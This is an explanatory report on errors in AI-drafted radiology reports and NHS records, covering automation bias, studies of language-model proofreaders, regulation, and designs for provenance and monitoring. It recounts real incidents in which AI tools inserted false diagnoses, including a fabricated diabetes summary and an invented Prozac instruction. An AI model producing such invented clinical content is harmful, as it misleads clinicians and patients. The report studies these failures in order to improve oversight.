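In most of these experiments, the wrong output was a category or a mark on an image, and a skilled reader could find evidence against it in the image. Nothing in the October 2026 scan contradicts the word "new", so experience should protect the radiologist less. One benefit of reading the scan before seeing the draft is that the radiologist would have to decide independently whether the nodule was new. That might prompt a search for an older scan, though the radiologists in the mammography study described earlier requested prior mammograms in at most a third of cases.

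### The First Read study

Wrong output can mislead radiologists, but AI drafts may still improve their reports on average. Aidoc released evidence for this on 30 November 2026. According to Imaging Technology News, independent subspecialist radiologists reviewed reports on more than 20,000 CTs and chest X-rays without knowing which ones a colleague had produced with First Read. They scored the reports on a scale adapted from RADPEER, a system radiologists use to rate each other's reports.

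| | Without First Read | With First Read |
|---|---|---|
| CT: reviewer agreed with the report | 94.5% | 97.0% |
| CT: discrepancy likely to be clinically important | 4.4% | 2.4% |
| Chest X-ray: reviewer agreed with the report | 93.9% | 96.2% |
| Chest X-ray: discrepancy likely to be clinically important | 4.8% | 3.3% |

That amounts to 20 fewer important discrepancies per 1,000 CTs and 15 fewer per 1,000 X-rays. Blinding strengthens the study because reviewers could not favour or punish a report for its use of AI. But Aidoc makes the software, announced the results itself, and describes the study as preliminary. The comparison is fair only if both groups of reports covered similar patients and came from similar radiologists.

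These results fit the automation-bias experiments. If an AI tool were right 90% of the time and affected readers as it did in the experiment that gave feedback after a first reading, average accuracy would rise by 0.9 × 13.4 − 0.1 × 4.8, or about 11.6 points, but readers would still do worse on the cases the AI got wrong. Curtis Langlotz, a radiologist at Stanford, expects AI to make some mistakes that humans would not, even where it is more reliable on average, according to Knowable Magazine's *AI won't replace radiologists but will change their jobs*.

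The First Read rates combine all kinds of discrepancy, so they don't show whether the reviewers counted a missing prior as an error. A reviewer who received the same images and list of priors as the original radiologist would agree that the nodule was new. The problem could also be too small to notice in the combined rates. In the worked example, failed searches led to 20 false findings per 10,000 scans, or 0.2%. An extra error on 0.2% of CTs would only reduce a 2-point improvement to 1.8 points.

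Reviewers can be critical when their only task is to judge a report. Mass General Brigham and the American College of Radiology ran an independent test in 2025 with 113 participants, 117 cases and 2,840 evaluations. Mall and colleagues report that participants found drafts from Harrison.Rad 1, the predecessor of the model described earlier, clinically acceptable in 65.4% of evaluations, compared with 79.6% for radiologists' reports.

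Radiologists sign off on reports under more time pressure. At Northwestern University in Chicago, some radiologists became 40% more efficient with an AI system that drafts a report that is 95% complete, according to *AI Can Boost Radiologists' Efficiency Without Sacrificing Accuracy*. If a hospital plans its staffing around such gains, a radiologist may have little time to look for an earlier scan when nothing in the draft suggests that one exists.

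### How well language models proofread reports

Language models can be very good at finding errors that are visible in the text. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Model–Assisted Radiology Report Quality Assurance*, tested Qwen3 on 95,582 real reports from a hospital in Kunming, China. Junior radiologists had drafted the reports and senior radiologists had reviewed them as usual. For the study, two senior radiologists then checked every report and labelled the errors, and Qwen3 checked the reports independently. The two radiologists found at least one error in 4.6% of the reports. Qwen3 flagged 99% of those, and 90% of the reports it flagged did contain an error.

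On 300 reports known to contain errors, Qwen3 found and correctly classified 96% of the errors, compared with 45% to 67% for three radiologists. It took about 6 seconds per report, compared with about a minute for the radiologists. The measure somewhat understates how many errors the radiologists noticed, because an error they put in the wrong one of five categories counted as a failure. Qwen3's performance remained fairly strong at a second hospital, where its balanced accuracy over 44,839 reports was 94%.

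However, Wang and colleagues counted only errors that a reader could find in the text, such as a finding missing from the impression, a contradiction, a wrong side or a wrong unit. The two radiologists who set the reference answers saw neither the images nor the patients' records. To protect privacy, they also removed the examination dates. By this standard, the draft in the nodule example contains no error, and a model that reported none would be marked correct.

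Akinci D'Antonoli, Adams and colleagues (2026), in *GPT-4.1 and Llama 3.3 70 fail to detect clinically relevant errors*, had much worse results with two older models. They made four copies of each of 256 reports and put one serious error into each copy. The models worked "zero-shot", which means that they received no examples and no specially refined instructions. GPT-4.1 noticed that something was wrong in 66.5% of the 1,024 copies, and Llama 3.3 did so in 54.0%. GPT-4.1's detection rate depended heavily on the type of error:

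| Type of error | Example | CT | MRI | X-ray |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong place in the body | A brain lesion moved from right to left | 81.7% | 49.0% | 79.2% |
| Physical impossibility | "Metal calcifications" in the brain | 46.2% | 33.7% | 47.9% |
| Contradictory diagnosis | "Stable" cancer changed to "progressive" | 88.5% | 71.2% | 75.0% |
| Inappropriate recommendation | An urgent CT after normal findings | 72.1% | 79.8% | 85.4% |

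Every copy contained an error, so the test can't measure false alarms, and a model that flagged every copy would have scored 100%. The change from "stable" to "progressive" is much easier to catch than a false "new", though the two look similar, because findings elsewhere in the report contradict it. In the nodule example, the whole draft describes a new nodule, so nothing in it contradicts the error.

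Better instructions help models catch errors in the text. *RadCoT* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) had seven models check anatomy, measurements, agreement between sections, agreement between findings and impression, completeness, and terminology, in that order. Their average F1 score rose from 0.77 to 0.85. For errors of interpretation, such as advice to observe a large mass that needs immediate treatment, it rose from 0.57 to 0.75. But none of the six steps compares the report with the archive, so a model could follow them all and still pass a draft that overlooks an earlier scan.

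### False alarms when errors are rare

A proofreader that works well on a test full of errors can be tiresome in a hospital where most reports are fine. The share of its alerts that are correct is its positive predictive value (PPV):

PPV = *Se* × *p* / [*Se* × *p* + (1 − *Sp*) × (1 − *p*)]

Here *p* is the share of reports with an error, *Se* is the share of faulty reports that the proofreader flags, and *Sp* is the share of clean reports that it does not flag. Li and colleagues used *Se* = 75% and *Sp* = 91% to illustrate how their method might perform in practice. The table applies those values to 1,000 reports, and its last row uses the 0.2% rate of false findings from the worked example.

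| Reports with an error | Faulty reports flagged | Clean reports flagged | PPV |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 150 | 72 | 68% |
| 10% | 75 | 81 | 48% |
| 5% | 38 | 86 | 30% |
| 2% | 15 | 88 | 15% |
| 0.2% | 1.5 | 90 | 1.6% |

At an error rate of 2%, staff would check about 103 reports to find 15 errors. The last row is still too optimistic for the nodule error, because it assumes that the proofreader catches three quarters of the false findings. If the text contains no evidence of the error, the proofreader will flag a faulty report no more often than a clean one, here 9% of the time. *Se* then equals 1 − *Sp*, and the formula reduces to PPV = *p*. In 10,000 reports, the proofreader would raise about 900 alerts and catch about two of the 20 false findings by chance. Staff who investigated an alert would also have no hint to look for an older scan.

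In *Improving Radiology Report Error Detection Using a Multipass Large Language Model*, Kim, Lee and colleagues measured false alarms on 1,000 reports marked as error-free in a public collection. With a single prompt, OpenAI's o3 flagged 192 reports, of which about 12 contained a real error, a positive predictive value (PPV) of 6.3%. In a three-step design, a small, cheap model extracted the relevant text, o3 listed possible errors, and o3 then re-examined each one. This design flagged 88 reports, about 14 of them correctly, which raised the PPV to 15.9%. It also cut the cost of running the models from $9.72 to $5.57 per 1,000 reports, excluding staff time.

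The extraction step keeps only the findings and the impression. This removes distractions, but also the clinical history and the line that lists earlier scans, where a mention of one is most likely to appear. In the test collection, 54% of the CT reports had a separate comparison section. A proofreader meant to catch missing earlier scans would need to keep that section.

The rarity of errors explains only part of the gap between this PPV of 16% and the 90% in Kunming. The three-step design flagged about 7.5% of error-free reports, while Qwen3 flagged about 0.5%. Even if the three-step design caught every error in a hospital where 4.6% of reports had one, its PPV would be only about 39%. The models, reports and definitions of an error all differed, so it isn't clear which of them explains the rest of the gap. A hospital should therefore measure the false alarms on its own reports before it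 relies on a proofreader.

### What a reviewer would need to see

A radiologist or a proofreading program could do more about the nodule error if the draft came with information about the search.

| Information | What it would show in the nodule example | How it would help |
|---|---|---|
| Archives, patient numbers, dates and examination names searched | One patient number, the past five years, no results | The radiologist can see how narrow the search was |
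| Priors found, used and set aside | None, or only the 2022 CT | A gap may look odd for a patient with regular follow-up |
| Earlier scans mentioned in letters and old reports | The October 2024 CT, if anyone mentioned it | It directly contradicts the search result |
| The patient's own account | A chest CT for a cough two years ago | It gives staff a reason to search again |
| Other patient numbers linked to the same person | The second number, if an index links the two | The software can repeat the search under that number |

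The search list would help the radiologist judge how far to trust the word "new", although it would not prove that a scan is missing. If it showed that the agent had tried only one patient number in a group with several hospitals, the radiologist could ask staff to check the others and use category 0 in the meantime. The automatic comparison suggested earlier, between the priors found and the scans mentioned in letters, should also cause far fewer false alarms than asking a language model to find errors in the report, because it would raise an alert only when the two disagree.

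Few radiologists would want to read a search log for every scan, so the software could show it only when a draft report describes a lesion as new or cites no earlier scan. Given the experiments on automation bias, it should probably show the log before the radiologist reads the impression and decides whether the lesion is new.

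## False diagnoses in English patient records: two real incidents

Two incidents in England's National Health Service (NHS) show how a false draft can get past a human check and affect a patient. In the first, which became public in July 2025, diagnoses of diabetes and suspected heart disease were added to a healthy man's record. In the second, from August 2026, a test result that ruled out nerve damage became a diagnosis of nerve damage.

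One tool summarised letters and the other took notes during consultations. Neither searched an image archive or read a scan, so the incidents are evidence only about the last steps of the chain, where a person checks and saves a draft and other people start to rely on it.

### A man with tonsillitis and a record of diabetes

A man in his mid-20s in London who had never had diabetes was invited to diabetic eye screening. In *UK health service AI tool generated a set of false diagnoses*, Nolan (2025) reported in Fortune that a nurse questioned the diagnosis at a blood test the next day and looked through his notes with him. When the man later obtained his full record, he found that the entry that introduced the diabetes was labelled "generated by Annie AI".

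Annie, a tool from Anima Health, processes documents that arrive at a GP (family doctor) practice and suggests a summary and clinical codes for staff to review. The false entry appeared around the time the man went to hospital with severe tonsillitis. It described chest pain and shortness of breath, probably from heart disease, and listed type 2 diabetes with drugs and doses, but didn't mention tonsillitis. It gave the hospital's address as 456 Care Road, Health City. That looks like placeholder text, so Annie may have generated a sample letter rather than misread a real one. Anima did not respond to Fortune's questions, and the cause remains unknown.

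Matthew Noble, a doctor who spoke for the NHS, said that the medical summariser, the member of staff who reviewed the draft, had noticed the mistake and started to correct it, but was then distracted and saved the original version.

| Link in the chain | Evidence |
|---|---|
| Annie drafted the false summary | Documented: the entry names Annie, and Fortune reviewed the record |
| The summariser noticed the error but saved the wrong version | Noble's account |
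| The man's record gained a diabetes code | Inferred: the screening list is built from codes, and Annie suggests codes |
| The false entry led to the screening invitation | Presumed by Fortune |
| A nurse questioned the diagnosis | The man's account |

The inferred and presumed links are very likely, because people normally get onto the screening list through a diabetes code in their GP record. The alternative is a manual referral, and nobody had an obvious reason to refer a healthy man.

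### Human error or a predictable result

Noble called the incident a "one-off case of human error" and stressed that a person must review every document before the practice files it. Another NHS employee told Fortune that such mistakes are "fairly inevitable" when an AI system produces completely inaccurate summaries.

Both can be right, because the number of false entries depends on how often the drafts are seriously wrong and how often reviewers slip. Suppose a tool drafts 100,000 summaries, and the reviewers notice every serious error but save the wrong version once in every 200 corrections. If 1% of the drafts are seriously wrong, the reviewers make 1,000 corrections and about five false summaries reach the records. If only 0.01% are seriously wrong, they make ten corrections, and a false summary gets through about once in every 20 batches of that size. These rates are invented. Neither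 Noble nor the employee gave real ones, so there is little evidence that the error was a "one-off".

Here the summariser caught the error, but it reached the record anyway. The worked example of the lung nodule assumed that a reviewer who catches an error also stops it. A stricter review would not have helped much, but software that discarded the rejected draft might have.

Anima now offers a safeguard against this kind of slip. According to Anima's *High impact code warnings*, a practice can list codes that would have serious consequences if wrong. When someone is about to save a listed code that Annie suggested, the software asks them to confirm it or go back. That reminder would have been enough for a summariser who already knew the diabetes was false. However, the practice has to switch the warning on and choose the codes itself. The warning also doesn't cover codes that staff add by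 hand or the text of the summary.

### How "null demyelination" became a diagnosis

The second incident involved an AI scribe, also called ambient voice technology, which listens to a consultation and drafts the note for the record and often a letter to the patient. A patient was told they had demyelination, the nerve damage behind multiple sclerosis, after the scribe left out the word "null" from the test result "null demyelination", according to The Next Web's *AI scribes are getting drug names and diagnoses wrong in NHS records*. The article follows a Guardian report on a warning from Healthwatch England, the official patient watchdog.

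The patient was probably the one who noticed the error. Healthwatch England's *What does the public think about AI scribe use in healthcare* quotes a patient who spotted a misdiagnosis in a summary because they were a healthcare professional. The error was eventually corrected, and the patient was told it was a typo. The quotation doesn't name the condition, so it may describe the same case or a similar one. A patient without medical training could easily have believed the summary.

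The published accounts don't establish whether the scribe lost the word "null" during speech recognition or when it summarised the conversation. If the transcript was correct and the summary dropped the word, anyone who compared the two would see the error. If the speech recognition missed the word, the summary would match the faulty transcript, and only the original test result would expose the mistake. A program that checked summaries against transcripts would miss that mistake. The checkpoints in the nodule example had the same weakness because they relied on the failed search.

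Healthwatch England's warning covered other errors. One scribe replaced a drug with another that had a similar name. Another left out a consultant's instruction to get a repeat prescription for migraine medicine. A third recorded that a doctor had told a patient to continue taking Prozac, which the doctor had neither prescribed nor discussed. The Prozac instruction seems to have been invented, although The Next Web describes such errors as slightly wrong versions of real sentences rather than invented facts.

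None of this shows how often scribes make mistakes. Healthwatch England collected 44 stories from people who chose to respond, one of whom praised a clinic letter for being more accurate than earlier ones. Healthwatch says it is unclear whether scribes make more or fewer errors than clinicians who write their own notes.

In one incident, the man in London knew that he didn't have diabetes, and in the other, the healthcare professional recognised a wrong diagnosis, so both had reason to doubt the record. But a patient can't feel whether a 7 mm lung nodule is new or two years old. They could at most remember the earlier CT and ask why the report doesn't mention it.

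### Where a saved entry goes next

Other systems act on a GP record without anyone reading it. Practices store diagnoses as codes from SNOMED, a standard dictionary of clinical terms. *Diabetic eye screening* (2026), the government's guidance for local screening services, describes the route the man's diagnosis probably took. Each month, a national system extracts the details of everyone with a diabetes code and sends them to the local service. The service should screen newly diagnosed people within three months of receiving their details.

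The service also has to compare each extract with its own list, but this only reveals differences between the two. If a practice has coded a healthy man as diabetic, he will soon be on both lists, and the comparison will not reveal the error. NHS Digital's *General Practice to Diabetic Retinopathy Screening (GP2DRS)* acknowledges that the extract relies entirely on correct information in GP systems.

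If the practice deletes the code, the man drops out of the next extract, and the service must ask the practice why before removing him. A false diagnosis can put a patient on the list automatically, but he comes off only after someone notices the error and staff confirm the change. This caution is reasonable, because a service that removed people too readily might miss someone who was going blind.

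Deleting a code doesn't change text that people have already copied, and copying is common in medical records. Steinkamp, Kantrowitz and Airan-Javia analysed 104 million clinical notes for *Prevalence and Sources of Duplicate Information in the Electronic Medical Record* (2022) and found that 50.1% of the words duplicated earlier documentation. About half of the duplicated text, or roughly a quarter of all the words, came from a different author.

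The share has also grown. *Length and Redundancy of Outpatient Progress Notes Across a Decade* found that the median redundancy of notes at an academic medical centre rose from 47.9% in 2009 to 58.8% in 2018. In 2018, templates supplied 56% of the text in the average note, while copying and pasting supplied 15%. A template that pulls in a patient's list of diagnoses would repeat a false diagnosis in every new note, without anyone choosing to copy it.

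Grattan, Florig and colleagues (2026), in *The Growing Use of Copy-Paste and Its Impact*, give an example similar to the nodule case. A note from an intensive care unit in Portland, Oregon, contained the words "No new imaging", which the author had copied from a note two days earlier, although the patient had had two X-ray examinations in the past 24 hours. The statement may have been true when first written, but it was false by the time it was copied. "No prior available" in a radiology report could become false in the same way if the earlier scan turned up later and someone reused the old wording.

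These studies measured how much text people duplicate, not how long a false diagnosis stays in a record. Steinkamp and colleagues and Grattan and colleagues also studied American hospital systems, where doctors write long daily notes, and duplication may differ in English GP records. But anyone adding to a record has good reason to carry a diagnosis forward, so it may well remain there longer than the average sentence.

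### When language models read the record

Language models now read patient records as well as write them, so they can also spread false entries. In the Charité experiment, agents made more high-severity errors when a letter, referral or outside report contained a misleading statement, and they often cited that document as their source.

A false diagnosis in the record itself might mislead a model more often than the misleading statement misled the Charité agents. They could sometimes reject that statement because the department's own report contradicted it. The man's false diabetes diagnosis was part of his official GP record, so a model that summarised the record faithfully would repeat it.

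AI-written text can also make a record less useful without adding a false diagnosis. Liu and Nguyen (2026), in *AI in the Clinical Documentation Loop*, had language models write an account of a hospital stay from the patient's records. The accounts were slightly but consistently worse when the records contained summaries by a language model than when the records contained the same amount of copied or templated text, so the length of the record can't explain the difference. One possible reason is that summaries, unlike copied text, may drop details that the next model needs.

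Liu and Nguyen also worry about "diagnostic overcall", in which a diagnosis that a doctor was only considering goes into the record. The entry about the man in London listed "likely" angina. If a later summary left out "likely", the next reader would see an established heart condition.

### How often records are wrong without AI

Medical records contained many errors before these tools arrived. Pharmacy Business' *1 in 4 adults have spotted errors in their NHS medical records* reports on a survey of 1,800 adults in England that Healthwatch England commissioned in March 2025. Of the adults surveyed, 23% had noticed something wrong or missing in their records. Of those, 9% said the record listed a condition they didn't have. That is about 2% of everyone surveyed, or roughly 37 people.

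The true figure could be higher, because many people have never looked at their records, or lower, because some may have forgotten a diagnosis or never heard about it. The survey didn't separate entries made with AI from the rest. But AI scribes were still new in March 2025, and Healthwatch England mainly blamed inaccurate notes by staff and poor connections between services. Some people had found information about a relative with a similar name.

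Errors of this kind can affect care. Among the people who had noticed a problem, 13% said they had missed important tests or treatment, 10% had received the wrong medication, and 12% had been refused treatment. These figures include missing information as well as false entries, so they don't show the effect of false diagnoses alone.

Grattan and colleagues compared the copied text in 173 intensive care notes from 2022 with test results, drug records and orders. They found 521 errors, about three per note, and 86% of the notes had at least one. Most of the errors (61%) were omissions, such as an antibiotic missing from the plan. The other 201 were wrong or outdated statements, a little more than one per note.

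That rate is much higher than the 2% in the survey because the two studies count different things. Treatment in intensive care changes from hour to hour, and an outdated line about a drug counts as an error even if nobody acts on it. A single reviewer also judged all the notes. The reviewer looked only at copied text, so the study can't show whether typed text would have been more accurate.

A fair test of a scribe or an agent would compare its records with ones that staff wrote for similar patients. If about 2% of people already have a false condition on file, a tool that adds some false diagnoses could still make records more accurate overall by preventing more than it adds. However, its errors may be more uniform than those of staff, because a fault in a widely used tool can produce the same mistake in hundreds of practices rather than one.

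### The dispute over medical device rules

In Great Britain, the Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA) regulates medical devices, which can include software. The NHS's *Determining if a technology is a medical device* describes Class I as generally low risk, Classes IIa and IIb as medium risk and Class III as high risk. The maker of a Class I device self-certifies that it meets the rules and then registers it, according to the website MedDeviceGuide. An outside organisation must certify devices in Class IIa and above. Since June 2025, device makers have had stricter duties to monitor their products in use, and they must report serious incidents to the MHRA.

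Annie had Class I status when the false diabetes entry became public. In June 2025, NHS England required at least Class I for any voice tool that writes summaries, as quoted in Anima's *Full Compliance with NHS England AVT Requirements* (2025). Anima's scribe was in Class I, and the company was seeking Class IIa.

The position changed on 29 July 2026 with MHRA's *Ambient voice technology-enabled products* (2026). Under this guidance, many scribes are not medical devices at all:

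| What the voice tool does | Medical device? |
|---|---|
| Transcribes or summarises a consultation for a clinician to check | No |
| Suggests codes for conditions that someone named in the conversation | No |
| Drafts a letter or discharge summary from existing information | No |
| Only summarises, but its maker advertises that it guides diagnosis | Yes |
| Suggests diagnoses or treatments | Yes |
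| Saves notes and orders tests without a clinician's review | Yes |

Whether a scribe counts as a medical device depends on its intended purpose, which MHRA takes from the maker's instructions, labels and advertising. Two scribes that work identically can therefore have a different legal status. A device that provides decisive information for a diagnosis belongs in Class IIa. By the same reasoning, an agent that judged a nodule suspicious and ordered the next CT would be a device, although this guidance covers only voice tools.

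An unintended output doesn't normally change a product's purpose. A scribe that turns "null demyelination" into demyelination has in effect given the patient a diagnosis, but it can still count as a note-taking tool. The MHRA expects makers to reduce the risk of invented content through product design rather than rely on warnings. Annie works from documents instead of speech, so the guidance applies to it only by analogy. Its summaries and suggested codes resemble the tools in the first three rows.

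The Royal College of Physicians' *RCP expresses concern over MHRA decision* objects that a summary is more than a transcript, because the software selects which information is important enough to include. If it leaves out something that matters, the doctor's decision may change. The college also expects individual clinicians and hospitals to bear more of the responsibility for errors. According to BMJ Group's *AI scribes*, other critics point out that doctors now have to judge the accuracy of products they aren't trained to assess.

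In *Ambient voice technology regulation* (2026), the industry association techUK welcomes the clarity of the guidance. The MHRA and NHS England also argue that other protections remain. Their joint letter, *Medical device regulation for ambient voice technology products* (2026), says that users must check and approve a tool's output before anyone relies on it for care. It asks hospital boards to make sure that staff are trained, incident reporting is clear, and someone considers the risk of automation bias.

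The Annie incident weakens one argument for returning to the old rule, because Class I status did not keep the false diabetes diagnosis out of the record. Outside certification under Class IIa might have found the problem with Annie's drafts, though it wouldn't have stopped a distracted person from saving the wrong version. The better argument for device status is that makers must report serious incidents. If they had to report cases like this one, the regulator could find out whether it really was a one-off.

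More evidence may come from HSSIB, the health service's safety investigator, which is investigating these tools, according to the law firm Mills & Reeve's *AVT* (2026). MedDeviceGuide expects the report in summer 2027. An independent commission set up by MHRA has called for continuous monitoring of AI devices in use and a way for the public to look up incidents, according to *Independent Commission led by NHS doctors sets out blueprint* (2026). The government and MHRA have promised to respond formally. As announced, both proposals apply to medical devices, so they would not cover a scribe that only takes notes.

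## Linking every finding to its source: designs for monitoring and correction

The man in London could trace his false diabetes diagnosis to a tool because the entry was labeled "generated by Annie AI". The label is a simple form of provenance, a stored record of where a statement came from. But it didn't show what had gone wrong. With fuller provenance, a hospital could see the evidence for a finding and, if the finding turns out to be false, look for the entries that depend on it.

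### A stored record of each comparison

In May 2026, Kazemzadeh and Naderi, of the company Xylemed in Dubai, proposed software that stores the evidence for a finding with the sentence about it. The software retrieves earlier images and reports and gives each lesion an identifier, such as NODULE-01, that stays the same from scan to scan, much as LesionAgent's registry does. It then pairs the current measurement with the earlier one, stores the date of the earlier scan and the image that shows the lesion on each scan, and proposes a status such as "stable". If the two scans differ in type or technique, the software displays a warning. The radiologist confirms or changes the match between the lesions and approves the sentence.

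The software also records how each piece of evidence was produced, because a measurement that a radiologist has confirmed deserves more trust than a model's unconfirmed outline.

The example in the proposal happens to be a stable 7 mm solid nodule in the right upper lobe, so its comparison record fits the invented case well:

| Field | 2024 CT found | Nothing found | Only the 2022 CT found |
|---|---|---|---|
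| Lesion identifier | NODULE-01 on both scans | NODULE-01 on the 2026 scan | NODULE-01 on the 2026 scan |
| Current size | 7 mm | 7 mm | 7 mm |
| Prior examination | CT, October 2024 | Empty | CT, 2022 |
| Prior size | 7 mm | Empty | Empty |
| Status | Stable | New (the closest of the five labels) | New |
| Image of the lesion on the prior | Series and image number | Empty | Empty |
| Source of the comparison | Earlier report and images | Empty | Earlier report and images |
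| Radiologist's review | Approved | Approved | Approved |

A program could use the empty fields in the middle column to reject "new" whenever the record names no prior examination, without interpreting an image or a sentence. The record in the right-hand column would pass that test, because it names a real prior and the radiologist has approved the comparison. It stores which prior the software chose but not how widely the software searched, so it would also need to include the list of archives and patient numbers suggested for sign-off.

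Kazemzadeh and Naderi say links to evidence work best for findings that are visible or measurable. For negative findings, they accept weaker support, such as the radiologist's review or the logic of the template. But calling a finding "new" is partly a negative claim, so a stricter design would require a link to the same spot on the older scan, where a reader could check that the lung was clear.

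Their list of possible failures includes comparison with the wrong prior scan. The safeguards against it include matching examination numbers and warning about differences in technique. The list omits priors that the search failed to find, and a mismatch warning can't appear without a second scan to compare. Elsewhere, they do name missing priors among the reasons why a system that did well on old data may fail in a hospital. Their main response is to display the limitation to the radiologist.

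Kazemzadeh and Naderi state that they report no clinical outcomes or validated performance, so their paper does not show that the proposed architecture works. In *Clinical AI agents* (2026), Ardic found the same lack of evidence for clinical agents in general.

Kazemzadeh and Naderi acknowledge that structured reporting can fail when it demands too much manual entry, and they want the software to collect most of the data from dictation and existing measurements. But a radiologist who still has to confirm 15 lesion matches for one patient may start to approve them without looking.

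### Agent One's fixed wording

Kazemzadeh and Naderi would let a model draft text as long as the evidence stays attached. *Agent One Technical Report* (Farez, 2026) describes Agent One, an imaging platform that restricts the wording instead. The platform combines an image archive, a radiology information system and a viewer with AI modules for mammograms, chest X-rays and brain MRI. In each module, deep learning models analyse the images first, and a separate stage drafts the report.

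For chest X-rays and brain MRI, the drafting stage uses rules to fill in fixed templates, so the same results always produce the same text. For mammograms, a vision-language model describes the images, and fixed rules decide whether the software may use that description. The software drafts a report only if it has classed the study as negative or benign. Every other study gets a standard text that leaves the interpretation to the radiologist. A physician must review, edit and sign every report.

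The report-writing models added the word "new" by themselves, which a fixed template can't do. But if an earlier step passes on the status "new", the template will print it every time.

Limiting which reports an AI system drafts could help more. Agent One does not read chest CTs, but suppose a similar system drafted reports only for nodules in Lung-RADS categories 1 and 2. After failing to find the 2024 scan, it would put the hypothetical nodule in category 4A, so the radiologist would get the standard text instead of a draft calling the nodule new. The radiologist would still lack the 2024 scan, but would have to judge the nodule's history without a suggested answer.

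The same limit would not prevent false reassurance. For example, a solid nodule that has grown from 3 mm to 5 mm in a year is category 4A. If the search missed the older scan, the software would treat the current scan as the first and put the 5 mm nodule in category 2. It would then draft a benign report and recommend the next CT in 12 months.

Farez reports tests of the mammography module on five groups of patients, a comparison of the X-ray module with three radiologists on 200 imaging studies, and several studies of the brain module. These results all come from the developers' own report, so outside testers have yet to confirm them. The tests mainly concern image analysis rather than how the system handles missing earlier scans.

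### What a hospital could count

Once an agent is in use, a hospital could watch for missed priors by keeping four counts:

| Count | Failure it can detect | Failure it misses | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Follow-up scans with no prior found | Searches that wrongly return nothing | Searches that return only some of the priors | Days |
| Findings reported as new | A large fault in search, detection or comparison | Occasional false findings | Weeks to a year or more |
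| Corrections at sign-off | Errors that the radiologist can see | Errors with no visible sign in the draft or images | Hours |
| Overlooked priors that turn up later | Missed priors of any kind, including partial searches | Priors that never turn up | Months or years |

How quickly the first two reveal a fault depends on how much they normally vary. Suppose a hospital reads 500 follow-up CTs a week, and 5% of them show a nodule that really is new. As in the worked example, every patient has a useful prior, the search misses 2% of these priors, and 10% of the scans affected by a miss show a stable nodule that the chain labels as new. Then a connection to another hospital's archive fails, and the search misses 6% of priors instead of 2%.

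| Scans per week | Before the fault | After the fault | Normal variation (one standard deviation) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No prior found | 10 | 30 | about 3 |
| New nodule reported | 26 | 28 | about 5 |

The fault shows up in the first count within a week. The second count rises by only two a week, so after *w* weeks the excess is 2*w* and the standard deviation is about 5√*w*. The excess takes about 56 weeks to reach three standard deviations, even if the hospital knows its usual rate exactly. The rate of new findings is therefore useful mainly for detecting large, sudden faults, such as a software update that makes the comparison step label most lesions as new.

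The first count only works if the hospital identifies follow-up patients from a source other than the search. A screening programme's records show which patients are in their second round, and a referral letter may mention an earlier CT. If the hospital counted only patients whose earlier scan the search had found, the failure rate would always be zero.

Corrections at sign-off are quick to collect but hard to interpret. If radiologists change fewer drafts each month, the drafts may be getting better, or the radiologists may be checking them less carefully. To guard against automation bias, Kazemzadeh and Naderi propose auditing which suggestions radiologists accept and reject. A hospital could also log corrections that someone starts but doesn't save, which might have revealed the slip in the Annie case.

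A small audit would give a better estimate of false findings than any of these counts. In the example, about one in 26 reports of a new nodule is false before the fault occurs. If staff took 100 such reports and searched for older scans by checking old letters or calling the patient, for instance, they would expect to find about four false reports. If they instead chose 100 reports at random from all follow-up scans, they would have about an 18% chance of finding at least one.

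Overlooked earlier scans can take years to surface because nobody is looking for them. Software could shorten the delay by checking for affected reports whenever an older scan reaches the archive or staff link two patient numbers. It would list all later reports on that patient that describe a lesion as new and did not use the older scan. To make this possible, each report must record which earlier scans the agent used, as Kazemzadeh and Naderi propose.

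Their monitoring plan covers user edits, discrepancies between readers, incidents and gradual loss of accuracy, but it doesn't count the priors that the search missed. Their plan for introducing the software includes a "shadow mode", in which the system processes real examinations but clinicians don't see its output. During that period, a hospital could measure missed priors by comparing those the agent finds with those that radiologists open for the same patients. The comparison would still miss any scan that neither of them found.

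Kazemzadeh and Naderi say that the legal requirements depend on the country, the software's purpose and how much it does without review, a factor that also determines which AI scribes count as medical devices in Britain. They refer developers to FDA guidance on decision-support software and AI-enabled devices, international standards for risk management, and US and EU privacy law. These references don't create a specific duty to count missed earlier scans. Kazemzadeh and Naderi also estimate how much regulatory scrutiny each function would attract, with less for template formatting and more for drafting an impression. They don't rate the search for earlier scans, although every comparison depends on it.

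### Tracing a false entry

Suppose that in March 2027 hospital staff notice that the two patient numbers belong to the same person and link them. The October 2024 CT now appears in the archive, and a radiologist sees that the nodule was never new. By then, several entries depend on the mistake:

| Entry | Is it still correct? | What to do |
|---|---|---|
| Size of 7.0 mm, October 2026 | Yes | Keep it |
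| "New" and Lung-RADS 4A in the October 2026 report | No | Change to stable since October 2024, category 2 |
| "New lung nodule, October 2026" in the health record | No | Correct it |
| "Stable since October 2026", category 3, in the January 2027 report | The statement is true, but the category is too high | Add the 2024 scan and correct the category |
| Order for a CT in July 2027 | No, it follows from category 3 | Cancel it and set a new date |

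FHIR, the data format used in the tests of record-searching agents, already has fields for many of the necessary links. According to *Resource DiagnosticReport* by HL7, the organisation that maintains FHIR, a report can link to its individual findings, its imaging study and supporting information, including earlier reports. A hospital could use the supporting information field to link to the report on the prior scan. But that field is optional, so if it is empty, a reader can't tell whether the agent found no prior scan or the software doesn't use the field.

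A separate provenance record can describe how an entry came about. HL7's *Resource Provenance* lists the record's main parts: the entry produced, the activity that produced it, the inputs, and the person, organisation or device responsible. Each input has a role, such as "source" for something the activity used or "revision" for an older version that the new entry replaced. HL7's *StructureDefinition AI Provenance*, a draft format, adapts this record for AI.

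Software could find everything that depends on a false statement by first collecting every entry whose provenance lists that statement as a source. It would then do the same for each of those entries, and repeat until it found no more. In the invented case, a search starting from the word "new" could find category 4A, the entry in the health record and the follow-up orders. A clinician would still have to review the results, because some entries that depend on a false statement are true.

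This method works poorly for a missed scan because provenance links an entry only to the inputs that the agent used, and the agent never used the 2024 CT. Someone who followed the links from that scan would not reach the October 2026 report. The hospital would have to search by patient and date instead, as in the automatic check described above.

Finding the cause also requires a record of the search. HL7 distinguishes provenance from an audit event, which a system creates when something such as a query occurs. The audit log could show that the agent searched under one patient number and received nothing. A replayable log of the agent's actions, like the one in MedFlowBench, would serve the same purpose.

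Some software tries to trace an agent's errors while the agent is still working. *SHIELDA* (Zhou, Chen and colleagues, 2025) linked a failure during one programming agent's work to a flaw in its earlier reasoning. The system responds to exceptions, which are problems the software has detected, but an empty search result may not register as one.

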